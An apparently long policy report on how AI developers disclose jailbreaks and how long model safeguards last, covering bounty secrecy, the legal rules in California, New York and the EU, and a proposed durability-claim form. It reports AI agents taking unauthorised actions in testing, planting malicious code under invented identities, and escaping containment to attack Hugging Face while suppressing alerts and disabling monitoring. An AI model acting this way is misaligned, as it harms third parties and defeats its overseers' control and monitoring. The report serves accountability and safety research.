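Anthropic's bounty contract bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's terms similarly restrict disclosure of all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer and then finds that it works on a rival's model may therefore break the contract by warning the rival.

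People who test models outside the bounties take a legal risk. Testing a model for harmful answers violates most developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect security researchers from lawsuits often don't cover jailbreaks. Their reports may also go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

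Google tells people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, which give them nowhere to describe a method of attack. It argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience gives some support to both views, since its trial of rapid retraining went well but its real repairs took longer than it hoped.

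One newer channel works much more like software disclosure. After the US government's action against Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a secrecy agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology. That is probably part of the reason, but a leaked answer about a pathogen could also do more lasting harm than one about a software flaw that somebody can patch.

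### What should stay secret

The case for secrecy is serious. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, every reader can use it, including those who mean harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives.

The comparison with software also weakens once a flaw has been fixed. A software patch usually closes the flaw permanently on every machine that installs it, but a classifier trained to stop one jailbreak may still miss close variations, which the published method could help an attacker find. If the method also works on an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

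These are good reasons to withhold prompts and harmful answers, in some cases permanently, but they don't justify hiding that a break occurred, when it occurred, or how long the repair took. Knowing that a developer fixed a universal jailbreak on 3 March after nine days would help an outsider a great deal in estimating how long the safeguard lasts, and would help an attacker very little.

The August 2026 proposal draws the line in roughly that place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to take four steps now:

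- Narrow the secrecy agreements, so that they cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the standard for a severe jailbreak in enough detail for a specialist to apply it, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrules the expert, its leaders would have to sign off and the case would appear in published statistics.
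- Keep reporting channels open all year and for all serious kinds of harm, rather than for a month or two around one product.
- Share jailbreak data and repairs with one another. An agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already allows this, but the public can't see how much its members use it.

The medium-term proposal is an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and set a limited embargo. Developers would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the repairs took.

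A store of working jailbreaks against every major model would attract thieves and need very strong protection. The funding could also give developers some influence over the grades. Those problems look manageable, since CERT/CC already holds dangerous information about unpatched software. The harder problem is that nothing obliges a developer to take part. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

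### Why missing reports make safeguards look durable

Suppose a safeguard breaks at an average rate of *λ* times a month, and each break has a probability *p* of reaching the public record. An outsider sees breaks at the rate *pλ*, so the apparent lifetime is

1 / (pλ) = (true average lifetime) / p

If a safeguard breaks every 30 days and one break in five becomes public, outsiders see a break every 150 days. The safeguard looks five times as durable as it is. More months of data won't correct the error, because four in five breaks will still go undisclosed.

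Underreporting also makes a clean record a poor guide to how hard a safeguard is to break. Anthropic's biological classifiers went nine months without a known public universal jailbreak, which makes public breaks more frequent than about one every three months unlikely. If only one break in ten becomes public, public and private breaks together could still have happened as often as every nine days. Anthropic's 2025 forecast was expressly about public jailbreaks, so unreported ones don't count against it.

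Nobody outside the companies knows *p*, and it surely varies. Hobbyists like to post their successes, while bounty hunters must stay silent and criminals have strong reasons to. Developers could narrow the range by publishing the number of jailbreaks reported to them privately. Even they would miss some jailbreaks, as Anthropic did when a single setting switched off both its filters and its logs. The Next Web notes that nobody could have found the affected traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.

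Hackers also have reasons to exaggerate, and a false claim of a jailbreak makes a safeguard look weaker than it is. But a developer can publicly dispute a false claim, as Anthropic did with Pliny's screenshots, whereas nobody can correct the record for a break they never heard about. On balance, the published record probably makes AI safeguards look more durable than they are.

Secrecy agreements may also weaken the tests. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to its terms, and one with relevant skills wrote that signing was "a lot to ask". If the best attackers stay away, the hours of testing without a successful attack come from a weaker group, and the developer can't tell how much weaker.

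Public tests can leave gaps too. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in its leaderboard tests. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard left out the strongest class of attacks, so the two findings are compatible, but a buyer who had read only the leaderboard would have overestimated the safeguard.

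### A tester left out

Government testers partly make up for these gaps, because they don't depend on a developer's bounty and can publish some of their results. UK AISI has been especially good at finding jailbreaks that others missed. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

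Ticong reports no explanation from Anthropic. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations does not seem to be the reason, because Mythos 5 was restricted in the same way after a US government review, and the institute had tested that model. An earlier test may also have strained relations. A few weeks before the release, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win the maintainer's approval. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour had contributed and paused some outside cybersecurity tests.

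Both explanations are guesses. If the published incident played a part, other testers would have reason to worry about losing access to the next model if they publish an embarrassing report. An ordinary contractual or security problem would not raise that worry, so Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion by giving its reason.

The timing of a test matters as well as its result. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had worked with early versions of its safeguards and data about its classifiers, and that their findings had led to changes. A tester who gets the model after release can still find a jailbreak, but by then attackers have the same model. The restricted Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which anyone can use but which blocks some work that Mythos 5.1 allows.

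### Herley's asymmetry

Even a complete record of breaks would not prove a safeguard secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that one successful attack shows a system to be insecure, but no amount of use without one shows it to be secure, because the attack may not have happened yet.

Herley argues that nobody can refute the claim "this safeguard will fail" unless it has a time limit, whereas a single break refutes "this safeguard will hold". Anthropic's undated prediction of a universal jailbreak is therefore irrefutable. So is a warning that prompt injection may never be fully solved, because no observation could show that it had been solved for good. People sometimes shorten Herley's argument to the slogan that nobody can falsify a claim of security, which is nearly the reverse of what he argues.

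The same reasoning applies to claims that a particular precaution is necessary. To refute "every secure account has a long password", someone would have to find a secure account with a short one, but nobody can observe that an account is secure. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't prove the account was secure, because a thief might still guess the password. He concludes that security advice tends to accumulate, because new attacks can justify adding a precaution but no evidence can show that one is unnecessary.

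The recall of Fable 5 fits that pattern, since one reported bypass led to a stricter filter. Later changes fit it less well. Anthropic relaxed its biology filter in August and allowed more security work in September, so precautions do get loosened when they annoy customers enough. But Anthropic had no observation that could show the old filters were unnecessary. It had to judge which requests were probably harmless, and an outsider who made different assumptions could not prove that judgment wrong.

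A time limit makes a claim about a safeguard much easier to test, but only if someone reports the breaks. "Someone will break this filter by 31 December" and "nobody will break this filter by 31 December" can both be proved false. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. If a bounty hunter breaks the filter in October under a permanent secrecy agreement, the public will wrongly conclude that the filter held.

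Mathematically proved guarantees can fail too. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core. Researchers proved that information in it could flow only in the ways its security policy allowed. Five years later, others discovered Spectre, a weakness in computer processors that let information leak in ways the proof had ruled out. The proof relied on assumptions about the hardware that turned out to be false.

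*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a fairly hopeful view of such failures, arguing that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, with each counterexample leading to a better claim. On that view, the first universal jailbreak of a new classifier is useful evidence, and a developer that publishes it helps everyone make better forecasts. The argument is convincing, but it describes what would be good for the field, and counterexamples to a company's claims usually harm that company.

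### When buyers cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars, but the same argument applies to filters. Suppose a filter that lasts a year costs $70,000 to make and is worth $100,000 to a buyer, while one that lasts a month costs $10,000 and is worth $20,000. If half the filters on sale are of each kind, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. The maker of the better filter loses $10,000 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only the poor filters remain, and the price falls to $20,000.

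The market for AI safeguards resembles this one in some ways. Buyers rarely know how much skilled effort went into attacking a filter, and some sellers' terms restrict independent tests. Buyers learn nothing from a claim such as "our safeguards are robust", because a seller can write it just as easily whether the safeguards last a month or a year.

The full collapse hasn't happened, though. The strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard resisted attacks that broke others dozens of times, and their developers had plainly put a lot of resources into achieving this. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the work by moving staff from other teams. Developers also care about accidents, government customers and their own safety goals, which Akerlof's simple model leaves out. Outside graders help a little too. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute,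 a non-profit group, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

Buyers can easily judge how often a filter blocks their own harmless requests, because they see each false alarm at once, but they cannot see a successful attack on someone else. Competition therefore gives developers a stronger reason to reduce false alarms than to reduce missed attacks. Anthropic cited users' complaints that its filters were too broad as a sign of the filters' strength. Those complaints are poor evidence, since a filter can block thousands of harmless questions and still miss a carefully disguised harmful one.

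Monitoring has a similar commercial cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public, lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter. Anthropic keeps that data partly to catch attackers, but customers can see the loss of privacy and not the attacks that the data helps to stop.

### One company, two audiences

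Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, in October 2026. US law requires a company to tell investors about the material risks of buying its shares, and investors can sue if it omits something important. A launch post, by contrast, is meant to show that a product is good and safe. Anthropic therefore had reason to describe its safeguards in two very different ways within five months.

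In its post on bringing back Fable 5, Anthropic wrote of "the strongest safeguards we've ever applied to a model". It used the phrase again during the share sale. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence.

Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The possible misuses it lists include "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its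 ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline". The risk of a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

Both sets of statements can be true, because the strongest safeguards a company has ever built may still be too weak for its next model. "Strongest ever" compares a safeguard only with the company's earlier ones, and "may" allows for any probability above zero, so readers learn almost nothing from either about whether the June classifiers would probably last until December.

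The prospectus is not necessarily a candid account of the risks. Lawyers add risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so they have a reason to include every danger but not to rank them. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing and thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", partly because it treated the largest risks briefly and indirectly. A very long list can have that effect because human extinction appears in the same chapter as equipment leases.

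### Racing and being caught

Investors may add to the pressure to release quickly. According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI releases a more powerful model first, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it was right to wait. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its success depends largely on having the best models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to slow the pace of development without the rest of the industry.

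A developer racing competitors to launch has less time to test a safeguard. To support a claim that the safeguard will hold for six months, testing alone would have to run for far more hours than any of Anthropic's bounties did. A competitor that skips such testing and writes "extensively red-teamed" can launch months earlier, and customers will have trouble telling which safeguard was tested more thoroughly.

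Admitting a weakness can also hurt a developer. The Fable 5 recall is an imperfect example, because Amazon found the bypass, rather than Anthropic publishing a flaw in its own safeguard. Amazon is Anthropic's partner but also sells access to rival models. One analyst told Fortune (2026) on 16 June that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy", and another thought the leader's setback wouldn't hurt Amazon much. Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the White House, as software norms would require. The government acted before Anthropic had a fix ready.

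The recall still showed developers that one confirmed bypass, even one with little effect, can take a product off the market. The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to put a price on that risk. When the government lifted the order, its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's valuation rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch thought this reversed half to three-quarters of the damage in the pessimistic case. These figures are one forecaster's model results, not market prices, but they suggest that the recall made bad outcomes much worse without changing the most likely one, which would matter to a cautious finance director.

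Candour worked better in a smaller episode a few days earlier. Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 disclosed a guardrail that acted without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported on 11 June that researchers and customers complained loudly and that the company promised to be more open about it. The disclosure brought Anthropic some bad publicity, but people were mainly angry about the silent guardrail. If the company had hidden it, it would have faced the same anger, and probably more, when somebody found out.

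### Reasons to be careful, and reasons to exaggerate danger

Concern for reputation discourages overclaiming when a false claim is likely to be exposed, because security researchers remember who boasted. The chance of exposure may be low for an ordinary filter company with few independent testers, but Anthropic and OpenAI attract thousands of people who would enjoy proving them wrong. This may be why the largest developers seldom make flatly false claims and prefer statements that stay true even after someone breaks the safeguard.

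States have added to the pressure. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

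Fear of liability can also lead a company to keep worse records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks, because the documents could later help prove negligence. Ignoring an email about a jailbreak leaves less of a record than replying to confirm the jailbreak. It is unknown whether this is why SpaceXAI did not respond, and having too few people to answer email would explain its silence equally well.

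Developers sometimes gain from making their products sound dangerous. In the same post that praised Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. That statement is both a warning and an advertisement to customers, such as banks, that want to find flaws in their own software. Firms that sell red-teaming also benefit when jailbreaks look common and severe.

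These pressures push in different directions, and developers have made too few forecasts to tell whether they tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Anthropic's one numerical forecast about public jailbreaks was too pessimistic. There is much better evidence that developers are vague than that they exaggerate. Vagueness protects them because rivals, regulators, investors and hackers could all use a precise claim against them.

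### What California and New York forbid

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates what developers of the most powerful models may say. The text in AGORA's database, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits these frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

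Developers are exempt if they honestly believed what they said and had reasonable grounds at the time. This should reassure a developer that wants to publish a probability. If it honestly estimates an 80% chance that a safeguard will hold, has decent evidence, and the safeguard fails, the statement was probably still lawful. A developer that published 80% while its own staff believed 30% would be at greater legal risk.

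Many safeguard claims fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer that misled the public about a filter meant to stop human hackers from using its model might therefore not break this part of the law, although ordinary consumer law would still apply.

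The reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but for misuse the definition requires actual harm, so a universal jailbreak that hasn't yet been used to hurt anyone doesn't qualify. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of incidents with the names removed, but these won't provide the missing register of safeguard breaks.

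A large developer faces a small penalty, at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and lawmakers added the good-faith exemption at about the same stage. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

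New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) on the New York State Senate's site. The amending bill, on the same site, copies California's ban and its exemption almost word for word. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers also removed a section that protected whistleblowers.

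The original act forbade developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in the documents it required, according to the National Law Review. The new wording also covers statements outside those documents and drops the word "knowingly", but it no longer mentions omissions, which are the usual problem with safeguard claims. The claim "No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" can be true and still mislead if the developer leaves out that another tester was making progress. A court could find such a claim misleading as a whole, though no one has yet tested this.

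Neither law requires a developer to say how long a safeguard should last. Both require it to review its safety framework at least once a year and to publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. A developer could meet these duties without giving any date or probability for its classifiers. A developer worried about the ban on misleading statements would be safest saying less.

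### The European question about conditions

The European Union comes closer to asking how long safeguards will hold. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how. A developer that follows the code is presumed to comply with the act. The European Commission could start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

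The code's Safety and Security chapter tells developers to set measurable limits for acceptable risk before they decide on a release. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each risk, including those from weapons and hacking, and compares these estimates with its limits. The developer then writes a report on the model that explains in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable.

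The chapter also calls for the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is the closest any of the three sets of rules comes to an expiry date. A condition can be more useful than a date. For example, a developer might write that its case for a hacking filter depends on nobody publishing a universal jailbreak that keeps working for more than two days. If someone did, the case would lapse that week, even if a fixed expiry date had not yet passed.

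But the public will seldom see a developer's estimate of when its safeguards will stop being good enough. CSET points out that developers have to publish only summaries, and only when a model may be riskier than others already on the European market and publication is necessary to manage the risk. Regulators could see the estimate, while hospitals and software companies that rely on the model could not. The developer also chooses its own limit for acceptable risk. And it can decline to sign the code and show compliance in another way, as Meta said in 2025 that it would.

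### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The case concerns containment and monitoring during OpenAI's own tests, not filters that stop customers from misusing a model. It matters here because the state argues that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were themselves unlawful.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The state calls the assurances "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the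 public". No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty, so old consumer law may be the stronger check on safeguard claims.

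Developers could also conclude from the suit that disclosure supplies evidence for a prosecution, or that withholding information makes one more likely. Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the complaint, he repeats OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he also attacks OpenAI for disclosing too little, and says it answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

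OpenAI's wording may be difficult to judge in court, because lawyers can argue at length about whether monitoring that missed an escape for days was "robust". A promise to detect any escape within 24 hours would have left them much less to argue about.

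## What a calibrated durability statement would look like

A durability statement needs an outcome, an adversary, conditions, a period and a probability. Few published claims by developers, researchers and standards bodies contain more than three of these.

| Claim | Outcome | Adversary | Conditions | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast of public jailbreaks, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No end date | No |
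| Fable 5 launch post, 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of injections, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only per attack |
| TAR resists hundreds of training steps, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TL-15 safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minutes of tool use, no date | No |
| NIST on 112-bit keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | One month ahead | No |

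None of them gives a probability that the whole claim will hold. OpenAI's 99.79% is the share of single attacks that failed in a test, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the model will resist attackers until the spring.

The last row comes closest to what an AI developer would need, and it shows how to turn red-teaming results into a statement about risk over time.

### From red-teaming to a risk estimate

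A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer hires red-teamers and plots how many harmful requests each one got answered against the hours they spent. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers can take the requests in any order, which makes their work easier than a real novice's. They earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have little reason to hold back.

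The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because repeatedly closing the red-teamers' accounts would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, the red-teamers see a notice whenever they would have been banned, and the developer adds hours to their totals for each one. A second team determines how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. If a red-teamer gets ten answers in 30 hours and would have been banned twice, and a new account takes 15 hours to obtain, the developer records 60 hours for those ten answers.

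The daily repairs also need adjusting for tests. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered in one afternoon, before the next repair, while a novice working on a long project could use only a few answers a day. During tests, the developer therefore repairs the safeguard after three successful answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give variations of each one to other red-teamers to test how well the repairs work.

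The combined curve shows how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work, and the uplift model converts that into expected harm per year. Risk is proportional to the number of attempts, so twice as many novices means twice the risk. The number of people searching for jailbreaks is not in the formula, and it affects the estimate only when the red team, which also monitors social media and black markets, finds a jailbreak that someone else has discovered.

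Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens after a safeguard breaks, so their model doesn't predict when it will break. They assume the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears without warning. Novices start their projects on random dates. When the jailbreak appears, each keeps the progress made so far and continues at the speed of someone with an unguarded model. For example, a novice who took 60 days to get as far as someone with an unguarded model would in 10 then progresses as that person would from day 11. Risk climbs and then levels off at a higher rate. The simulation shows how long the developer has to act after a break, but a durability statement also has to give the probability of a break.

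The safety case's conclusion expires after a month unless the developer runs a new evaluation, because each evaluation supports only a one-month forecast. The conclusion also lapses if the developer stops red-teaming or can't repair a dangerous weakness within the month.

Its support is weakest for the claim that the safeguards will stay switched on. The evidence is the developer's own procedures and the judgment that no outsider is likely to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards. But the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms came from an internal setting and involved no outsider.

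### Keeping the argument current

Engineers in older industries keep revising a safety case for as long as the system is in use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name but concentrate on the decision to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices its makers made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision already made. The criticism partly applies to Clymer and colleagues' misuse case, which begins with a finished model but does require the developer to keep testing after release.

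Makers of self-driving cars have a more practical tool, the safety performance indicator, a measurement chosen to show when a claim in the safety case may be false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard UL 4600 requires these indicators because designers base a safety case on assumptions about the world, which they then have to check against what the car encounters. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a car's safety argument should never be invalid while the car is in service, so a bad reading should lead to an update before the risk becomes unreasonable. For an AI safeguard, the number of days between the discovery of a jailbreak and its repair would make a good indicator. If there had been a published limit on that number, Anthropic's slow repairs would have triggered a formal warning.

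*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the idea to models that change every few weeks. The developer states which version each claim covers, compares every new version with the previous one, and dates all its evidence. If Anthropic had followed this pattern when it replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August, readers would have seen how the new version compared with the one testers had attacked before launch.

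The developer can also list in advance the doubts or events that would overturn its argument, which engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives each defeater a record of what would trigger it, how often it might occur, and at which stage of the system's life it matters. The record can include events that haven't happened yet, which current methods rarely revisit.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a developer state how long its safety case is valid and justify the figure. The paper examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The outside reviewers were particularly concerned because some of the abilities that would invalidate this argument also make a model more useful, so the company was working to increase them. They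 also wanted the safety case to explain what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

UK AISI gives the example of staff who learn that someone has posted a jailbreak on social media and consult the safety case to decide whether the remaining safeguards are enough. They could decide faster if the safety case listed the events that would invalidate its durability claim. Most of this work still lacks probabilities, although the forum post *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* mentions a proposal by Barrett and colleagues to attach them to the claims in a safety case.

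### A proposed form

The form below is this report's own proposal, and no developer or standards body uses it. Its nine entries are filled in for Heron 2, an invented model that customers use over the internet.

| Entry | Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Safeguard and version | Biology classifier 2.1 with account bans and monitoring. The claim carries over to any replacement |
| Harm | A universal jailbreak: one technique that gets answers to more than 75% of a secret set of dangerous biology requests, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give |
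| Adversary | Basic scientific training, skilled at jailbreaking, no inside access, and up to $20,000 for fees and labour at $100 an hour |
| Routes covered | The app, the programming interface, two cloud resellers and the contractors' platform. Forty exempt research customers are not covered |
| Evidence | 8,000 hours of paid attacks on version 2.1, which produced four universal jailbreaks, all since repaired, and a log of past repair times |
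| Probability and dates | 80%, from 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Repair time | Seven days from the first successful use |
| Events that void the claim | The developer withdraws Heron 2, or anyone can download an unguarded model that matches it on a named biology test |
| Judge | A named outside laboratory that holds the secret requests and can inspect the logs |

The developer claims an 80% chance that, before the end of June, no universal jailbreak costing under $20,000 to find will stay unrepaired for more than seven days.

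The threat model describes the adversary's two skills separately because a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Anthropic's draft severity scale also makes this distinction, scoring an attacker's expertise in hacking separately from their expertise in getting language models to cooperate. A threat model that describes the adversary only as a "novice" leaves out whether that person can write or buy a jailbreak.

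The list of routes includes the contractors' platform because of the gap at Anthropic that The Next Web described. If a covered route runs without its classifier for more than a week, the claim fails, even if nobody needed a jailbreak. Buyers can also see which customers are exempt.

Starting the seven days at the first successful use is strict, since the developer may not know about it yet. But if the seven days started when the developer found out, poor monitoring would make the claim easier to meet. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to begin work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed them, and to watch its reporting channels around the clock. Both promises should make repairs faster, but neither sets a deadline for finishing them.

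Better attack tools don't void the claim, because attackers' progress is one of the main things the probability has to account for. A new classifier doesn't void it either. Otherwise, a developer that expected the safeguard to fail could replace version 2.1 with version 2.2 to keep the failure from counting against its claim. The claim does end when an equally capable model without safeguards becomes available, because even a working safeguard then protects hardly anyone.

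Schneier and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed in June 2026, and a judge chosen beforehand could have settled the question. Kovacs reported that Anthropic had searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, but the company also had the most to lose. For Heron 2, the outside laboratory would run the disputed technique on the secret requests and publish the result.

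METR, which evaluates AI models, offers a precedent for how a judge could work. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, updated the review when it expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both versions with an account of the differences (METR, 2026). But a judge can lose access. Ticong reports that this happened to UK AISI when Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Under the proposed rules, the claim counts as failed if the developer shuts out the judge before the end date.

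### Where the 80% comes from

The developer of Heron 2 makes five assumptions:

- Finding a universal jailbreak takes 2,000 hours of skilled work on average. Paid attackers found four in 8,000 hours, and each stopped after spending $20,000, so all four were cheap enough to count.
- People attack the safeguard for 20 skilled hours a day in total. This includes bounty hunters, because a jailbreak that someone reports privately also counts if it stays open for eight days.
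- The claim lasts 181 days.
- One repair in ten takes more than a week, counting the time needed to notice the jailbreak.
- There is a 4% chance that a covered route will run without its classifier for over a week.

At 20 hours a day, attackers find a universal jailbreak every 100 days on average, or 1.81 in the whole period. One in ten stays open too long, which gives 0.181 late repairs on average. If breaks arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of having none is e^(−0.181), or 83%. The developer then multiplies by the 96% chance that no route loses its classifier:

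P = (1 − g) · e^(−λHDs) = 0.96 · e^(−0.181) = 0.80

Here *λ* is the break rate per hour, *H* the hours of attack per day, *D* the number of days, *s* the share of late repairs, and *g* the chance of an unprotected route. Each assumption can be changed on its own:

| Change | Probability that the claim holds |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Attackers put in 40 hours a day instead of 20 | 67% |
| A break takes 4,000 hours instead of 2,000 | 88% |
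| One repair in five is late, instead of one in ten | 67% |
| The chance of an unprotected route is 8% instead of 4% | 77% |
| Any universal jailbreak counts, however quickly repaired | 16% |

The probability falls by 13 points if attackers put in twice as many hours, and rises by 8 if the classifier takes them twice as many hours to break. Halving the share of late repairs would raise it by the same 8 points, and might cost much less than strengthening the classifier.

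The last line of the table shows how much the 80% claim depends on the seven-day allowance. The developer expects about two universal jailbreaks before July, but can still honestly claim 80% because it expects to fix them quickly. A reader who saw only the 80% might think the classifier itself was very hard to break.

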